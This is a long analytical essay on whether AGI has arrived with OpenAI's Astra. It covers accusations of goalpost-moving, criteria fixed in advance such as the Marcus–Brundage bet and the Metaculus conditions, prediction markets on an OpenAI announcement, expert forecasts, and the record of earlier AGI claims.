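In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the reliance on behaviour to functionalism, a theory that defines the mind by what it does rather than what it is made of. Marcus and his co-authors illustrate the objection with an old experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, even photographs they had never seen. The pigeons' correct answers didn't show that they could reason about people in any other setting.

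A contributor to Leiter Reports complains that Chen and colleagues "set the bar low if it suits them". He says they excuse a model from matching specialists in every field because no human could, even though no human has a model's memory or energy supply. He likens this to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing it with a bird and announcing that we have achieved flight. The difference in resources is a good reason to be less impressed by the models, but their abilities are still real.

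If either group of defenders is right, AGI arrived earlier than Brockman suggested. Chen and colleagues wrote about models that existed by February 2026, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig about models from 2023. Their arguments support the claim that Astra is AGI, but not Brockman's suggestion that people will date AGI to "about this time".

### Who is moving the goalposts?

Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of holding theories that "retreat before each new success" and always predict that AI will fail at something just beyond what it has already done. Musser agrees that this used to happen. When programs won at chess and Go, people in the field changed their account of what separates people from machines so that a distinction remained. He thinks AI companies are now trying to eliminate that distinction.

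Marcus and his co-authors accuse defenders of changing the standard. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in many environments, and that some people have weakened it to mean high benchmark scores or profitable work. The podcast *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) made the same charge against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, calling their claim "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

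The two sides even disagree about whether the economic definition raised or lowered the standard for AGI. Marcus and his co-authors treat it as a lower standard. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues complain that standards based on profit demand too much, such as perfect reliability. Both complaints are reasonable, because a system can be profitable without being intelligent, or intelligent without being profitable.

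Revising a test is justified when a system passes without the ability the test was meant to measure. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. Critics who then asked for expert judges and longer conversations were improving the test. ARC Prize also had good reason to keep most of its games hidden after its grid puzzles ended up in training data. In both cases, the critics could explain what went wrong, and they would have had the same doubts about a person who passed that way.

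Revising a test is evasive if the sceptic can't say what was wrong with the old one and just asks for something harder. Suppose a sceptic says that an intelligent machine could learn an unfamiliar board game from its rule sheet, and a model then does so. If the game's strategy guide was in the training data, the sceptic can fairly ask for a game invented after the model was trained. If the sceptic instead says that the model must now beat the national champion, the test no longer measures whether the model can learn a game, because nearly everyone who learns it would fail too.

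Companies can be evasive in the opposite direction, by dropping a requirement because their own product failed it or by leaving the definition of AGI unstated so that no failure can count. It is reasonable, though, to drop a requirement after finding that many intelligent people don't meet it.

Some of the best-known sceptics have not changed their criteria in this way. Marcus has committed to a list of tasks in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. ARC Prize, which declined to call Astra AGI, had warned months earlier that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI.

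### What they still disagree about without the word

*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment in Nature, criticises the question more than the answer. A contributor to Leiter Reports illustrates a similar worry with imaginary aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. People might agree about what the aliens do and still argue about whether it is a game. Some of the dispute about AGI is likewise about the word, and one way to find out how much is to ask each side what it expects a system to do, without using the term "AGI".

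LeCun and Chen would both predict that Astra, without a robot, will fail to fold a shirt, and they disagree only about whether that counts. Similarly, Bach considers the amount a model read during training a defect, while defenders consider it a cost the company has already paid. An experiment wouldn't settle either dispute, or whether an oracle that never sets its own goals should be called generally intelligent.

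Many of the disagreements are about what AI can do. People who think a long context is enough for learning on the job should expect an AI with excellent notes to judge dough as well as an apprentice after six months in a bakery, while those who consider frozen weights a serious obstacle should not. They should also disagree about whether a robot could learn to clear up a stranger's kitchen after watching someone for an hour, and whether a firm will be able to predict a model's mistakes well enough to check only one answer in twenty.

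The argument about how models work is partly about what "intelligent" means and partly about what the models can do. Maudlin would deny that his table was intelligent however well it answered, so no result could change his mind about it. Marcus and his co-authors also predict that systems producing the right answers by the wrong process will break down when conditions change. They cite medical studies in which accurate models became unstable after small changes to the data. Researchers could test Astra in the same way by giving it the same cases with the details reordered or an important scan missing, then checking whether its diagnoses change when they should.

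## Could criteria fixed in advance settle the question?

People find it harder to change their standard for AGI once they have written it down. In December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and bet on whether AI could do eight of them by the end of 2027. Forecasting sites have published conditions for AGI, and prediction markets let people trade on whether OpenAI will announce it. However, some of these attempts test something other than general intelligence.

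The order matters because anyone who chooses a test after seeing the results can choose a convenient one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of matching people on any given test for reasons unrelated to general ability, such as practice on similar questions. If a company names one test in advance and the model passes, luck is an unlikely explanation. If it runs 20 independent tests and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is

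1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Critics can select results too. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 tests has an 88% chance of failing at least one, if the results are independent. A critic can then claim that the failed test measured the ability that mattered.

A criterion fixed in advance can still be a poor one. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet that his company, HOC, would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (a program such as Lean) as competently as he could. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, marks his prediction false. But the systems that wrote this autumn's Lean proofs probably meet his definition. His criterion was precise and public, but it measured only one skill, so a program that could prove theorems that well and do nothing else would also meet it.

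A criterion that sounds clear can still be ambiguous. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By midyear, the post's author thought events had refuted it, but on a closer look found the matter less clear. Writing such a criterion means settling details that seem fussy at the time, such as whether a paper counts if a person chose the problem or corrected the draft.

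### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be "strong evidence for the G (General)" in AGI. If AI can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

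They said an ordinary adult could do four of the tasks, two were expert work, and four were at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The last column below is an estimate based on earlier sections' evidence about 2026 models, not a ruling by the bet's judges.

| Task | Level | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain its characters and plot twist | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
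| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Plausible |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Expert | Unclear |
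| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction books, almost unaided | Exceptional | Probably not |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, almost unaided | Exceptional | Probably not |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, almost unaided | Exceptional | Disputed |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Exceptional | Close |

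Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for the video-game task, and GPT-5.6 Sol had already finished Pokémon FireRed. But ARC-AGI-3 games advance only when the player moves, and the task covers "almost any" new game, including many that run in real time.

For the proof task, a system would have to convert all 20 papers that the judges gave it, drawn from different areas of mathematics. A system with a 95% chance of success on each paper would convert all 20 only 36% of the time. Claude's 17 million lines of Lean suggest that this is achievable, although Claude was writing out a proof it had helped to invent, and the test would use other people's papers.

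The discovery task leaves much to the judges' discretion. The Riemann hypothesis is famous enough to qualify, but a mathematician steered Claude towards the proof, and the judges would also have to decide whether a theorem counts as a scientific discovery. OpenAI's October manuscripts involved much less human help but contain no result as important.

Brundage needs AI to complete eight of the ten tasks, so he loses if it fails at the books, the screenplays and the discoveries. An AI with every ability of an educated adult would probably fail at those three, as nearly every person would. A commenter on the bet thought these tasks came closer to testing superintelligence than AGI. A win for Brundage would therefore be strong evidence of general ability, but he could lose even if AI had that ability.

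The judges also have to consider tasks that nobody has tried to do with AI. They can count such a task if it is technically feasible at a modest cost, with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work as a guide. This is fairer to the technology, since companies may ignore a task like writing obituaries because it would earn them little, but the judges then have to estimate what a system could do instead of observing what it did. A single system doesn't have to do all ten tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

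At odds of ten to one, Brundage would need a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%, to expect to break even. Fifty-four forecasters on the site Metaculus gave him 17% in January 2025, according to the site's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. But they put the chance that AI could answer questions about a novel before 2030 at 99%, and the chance that it could convert arbitrary proofs by then at 90%. In 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year.

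### Metaculus's two definitions

Metaculus asks when someone will build the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one. Each question has four conditions that a single system must meet.

| Question | Condition | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Reliably pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Not shown |
| Weakly general | Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Very probably |
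| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Score yes, training limit doubtful |
| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | Not shown |
| General | Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine | Not shown |
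| General | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari by controlling a robot, from instructions written for people | Not shown |
| General | Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | Very probably |
| General | Solve at least 90% of interview-level problems on the programming test APPS at the first attempt | Probably |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that a reader can interpret only by knowing something about the world. In "The jug won't fit in the cupboard because it is too tall", "it" refers to the jug, but if "tall" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the cupboard. Researchers once hoped that solving these schemas would require common sense, but language models became good at them years before anyone at OpenAI spoke of an AGI era.

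A model that can solve research-level mathematics would easily meet the SAT condition's requirement to beat three quarters of the school students who take the test, but it has probably read far more than ten past papers. The limit on past papers made sense when researchers trained small models on chosen data, but it is almost impossible to check for a model trained on much of the internet.

People disagree about which of the remaining conditions is hardest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picks the Turing test because it is the only one of the weaker question's four conditions that involves an opponent. A model can prepare for a fixed exam, but a judge can change tactics if they suspect they are talking to a machine. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations doesn't meet the condition, and the Loebner contest, which never awarded its silver medal, no longer runs.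 On Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader instead bet against an early result because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

Metaculus requires a unified system to rule out bundling a quiz program with a game program. The system must be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress while it plays a game. But a developer could satisfy this rule by training one large model on all four tasks, without making it any better at a fifth task.

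The questions are also slow to resolve because somebody has to show that a system meets the conditions, and OpenAI gains very little by proving that Astra can explore an Atari game from the 1980s. Brockman's remarks couldn't settle either question because he didn't mention any of the conditions.

This may help explain why the forecasts for weakly general AI moved later as AI improved. When a user set up the Manifold market, the median date on Metaculus was October 18, 2025. By September 2025, Metaculus's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* gave a median of November 12, 2027, with a 25% chance of a date after June 2032. Metaculus's list of AGI questions from late July 2026 gave August 23, 2028. Forecasters probably realised that the awkward conditions would take longer to meet, or that nobody was in a hurry to meet them.

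The median forecast for the stronger question has hardly moved this year. It was September 2032 in March, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 in the July list. Both forecasts were made before Astra's launch, but a better language model wouldn't necessarily help much with the model car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same conditions and shows an expected date in 2036. That date is an average, which is usually later than a median on such questions because a few people expect a very long wait.

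Meeting even the stronger conditions might not persuade people. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the market's creator hesitating to call the system that meets those conditions AGI, for instance because it can't develop new abilities for itself. The market is too small for the number to mean much, but the worry is reasonable, since someone could train a system to build the car and pass the exams.

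### Betting on an announcement

Some prediction markets avoid the problem of defining AGI by taking bets only on whether OpenAI will say it has arrived. A contract on Kalshi pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. In April 2026 traders gave this a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page that resells the contract. The Information, apparently in late 2025, found similar odds of 11% to 15% on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket for an announcement the following year.

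Whether Brockman's "we're there" counts depends on the market's rules. An older market, Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, accepted press releases, blog posts and "statements from key executives". If a market on Astra had used the same rules, traders who bet on "yes" would have had a strong case for a payout. Kalshi's contract instead requires an announcement by OpenAI, under the wording "Outcome verified from OpenAI". Brockman gave only a personal view, and Business Standard found no formal claim in the launch materials. "No" therefore seems the better ruling on Kalshi's contract, though a trader who bet on "yes" could fairly point out that Brockman is OpenAI's president. Public reports don't make clear how Kalshi treated his remarks.

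Either ruling would tell us what OpenAI announced, not what Astra can do. The price of such a contract mixes two probabilities, that OpenAI builds an AGI and that it uses the word. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it builds one by the deadline. If it would announce a real AGI 40% of the time and would make a false or premature announcement 10% of the time, the chance of an announcement is

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%

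But a 10% chance of success would give almost the same price if OpenAI had a 90% chance of announcing a real AGI and an 11% chance of announcing a false one. A trader could therefore do well in this market by understanding public relations, without knowing anything about AI.

### Asking experts to judge

Another option is to let people decide when the time comes, as the expert panel in OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft would have done. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks a standing panel of AI experts when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

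Those dates are conditional, so combining the two medians gives a rough probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, for AGI by 2050, rather than 50%. To meet the definition, a system has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Falling short in one occupation could delay agreement for years, and the panel might take a while to agree even after a system qualified. The survey took place in April and May, so it doesn't cover experts' reactions to Astra.

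Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, gives a much earlier date for AGI and a definition that is easier to meet. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he meant a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically can. He now calls this "minimal AGI". Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

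Legg's forecast is unusually old. In late 2011, he gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 on his blog, as IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI* recounts, and he repeated it to Patel twelve years later. A figure of 65% also circulates, but in the statements traceable to him up to September 2026, he gives 50%. That month, he told the Financial Times that he was still "comfortable" with 50% and that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

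By keeping his estimate at 50% for fifteen years, Legg implies that recent progress has made the next two years far more promising than an average pair of years looked in 2011, though he may never have thought of it that way. If someone in 2011 had spread a 50% chance evenly over the 17 years to 2028, and AGI had not arrived by 2026, they would have only about an 11% chance left for the last two years.

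Before anyone claimed to have built AGI, Legg also described how he would recognise it. Testers would compare a system with people on a very wide range of cognitive tasks. If it did as well as people on all of them, other teams with full access to the details of the system would spend months looking for an ordinary mental task on which it fell short. If they found none, he would call it AGI for all practical purposes.

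Legg's test fixes a procedure instead of a list of questions. It is much harder to prepare for than an exam because a company can't train its model on tasks that testers haven't invented yet. The result depends on who searches for failures and how hard they look. A lazy team would find nothing, while a very determined one might find an odd task that any system fails, so the testers would have to show that most people can do it. Nobody seems to have put Astra through a full version of this test. Astra would probably fail, because it still relies on software to remember anything from one session to the next, and Legg told Patel in 2023 that benchmarks neglected memory for particular events.

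Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder at DeepMind, has been less consistent. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI might be five to ten years away, and that by October 2026 he had shortened that to two or three. He listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems. He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI seriously, which is a reason not to read too much into his choice of words. Both men work for a competitor of OpenAI, but Legg committed to a definition and a date long before OpenAI existed.

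### The record of earlier claims

At least six times between March 2023 and March 2026, prominent people suggested that a particular model or the current generation of AI was already AGI or an early form of it. None of these claims won general acceptance, and the systems often did poorly in later evaluations. GPT-4, which Bubeck and his colleagues had called an early AGI, scored 27 out of 100 when Hendrycks and colleagues compared it with an educated adult. OpenAI's o3, which Tyler Cowen called AGI, scored about 3% on grid puzzles where the average person scored 60%.

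Few of the speakers had to withdraw their claims, because few had said what would prove them wrong. Cowen relied on his own impression of o3, so a low score on a puzzle test didn't contradict anything he had claimed. Altman did take back his remark that OpenAI had basically built AGI, but Jensen Huang announced AGI a second time. TechSpot notes that Huang cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw the first time and the launch of Astra the second, and says he sounded like someone trying to sell chips both times.

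By contrast, people expected OpenAI to announce AGI with GPT-5, and it didn't. Altman had written in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and traders were soon betting on whether the company would call its next big model AGI. At the launch in August, he called GPT-5 generally intelligent but said it still lacked something important to AGI as most people define it. His example was that the model didn't keep learning after its release.

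If that was a real requirement, Astra does not meet a standard that OpenAI's chief executive set a year before its president said "we're there". Brockman considers saved notes good enough, but he said so in an interview that came out only after the launch.

Forecasts with deadlines have a mixed record. Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, but Alpöge and Claude announced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis less than eleven months after the deadline. McLau was wrong about the date and the company, but much closer to the truth than most mathematicians would have expected at the time of his prediction.

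Cautious forecasters have made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In January, *Hurtling through 2026* estimated the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time, and by early March the estimate was clearly too low. Matthew Barnett and a colleague, Tamay, once offered people who expected AGI soon an even bet that no more than one of several milestones would occur by the start of 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists scores above 80% on every part of MMLU among the milestones, and traders there came to give the pair only an 8% chance of winning. Yet a model could pass most milestones of that kind without settling the argument about AGI, because it could score highly on exams and still fail at routine work such as completing an expense claim.

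The failure of six earlier claims doesn't make the seventh false. Later claims are more likely to be right than earlier ones, and Astra is much more capable than GPT-4, so the failure of a claim from 2023 is little evidence against one about Astra. But people in the industry tend to say AGI has arrived well before others agree. Their saying so again is weak evidence, because they might say it even if AGI hadn't arrived.

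An announcement of AGI would deserve more weight if the company making it had first committed to a test it could fail. Before the launch, OpenAI could have published its definition, the human scores Astra had to beat and the names of the outsiders who would run the tests, and promised to report the result either way. Even a narrower commitment would have helped, such as saying in August that it would call Astra AGI only if professionals preferred Astra's work to their colleagues' in most of GDPval's 44 occupations, and then letting somebody else do the grading.
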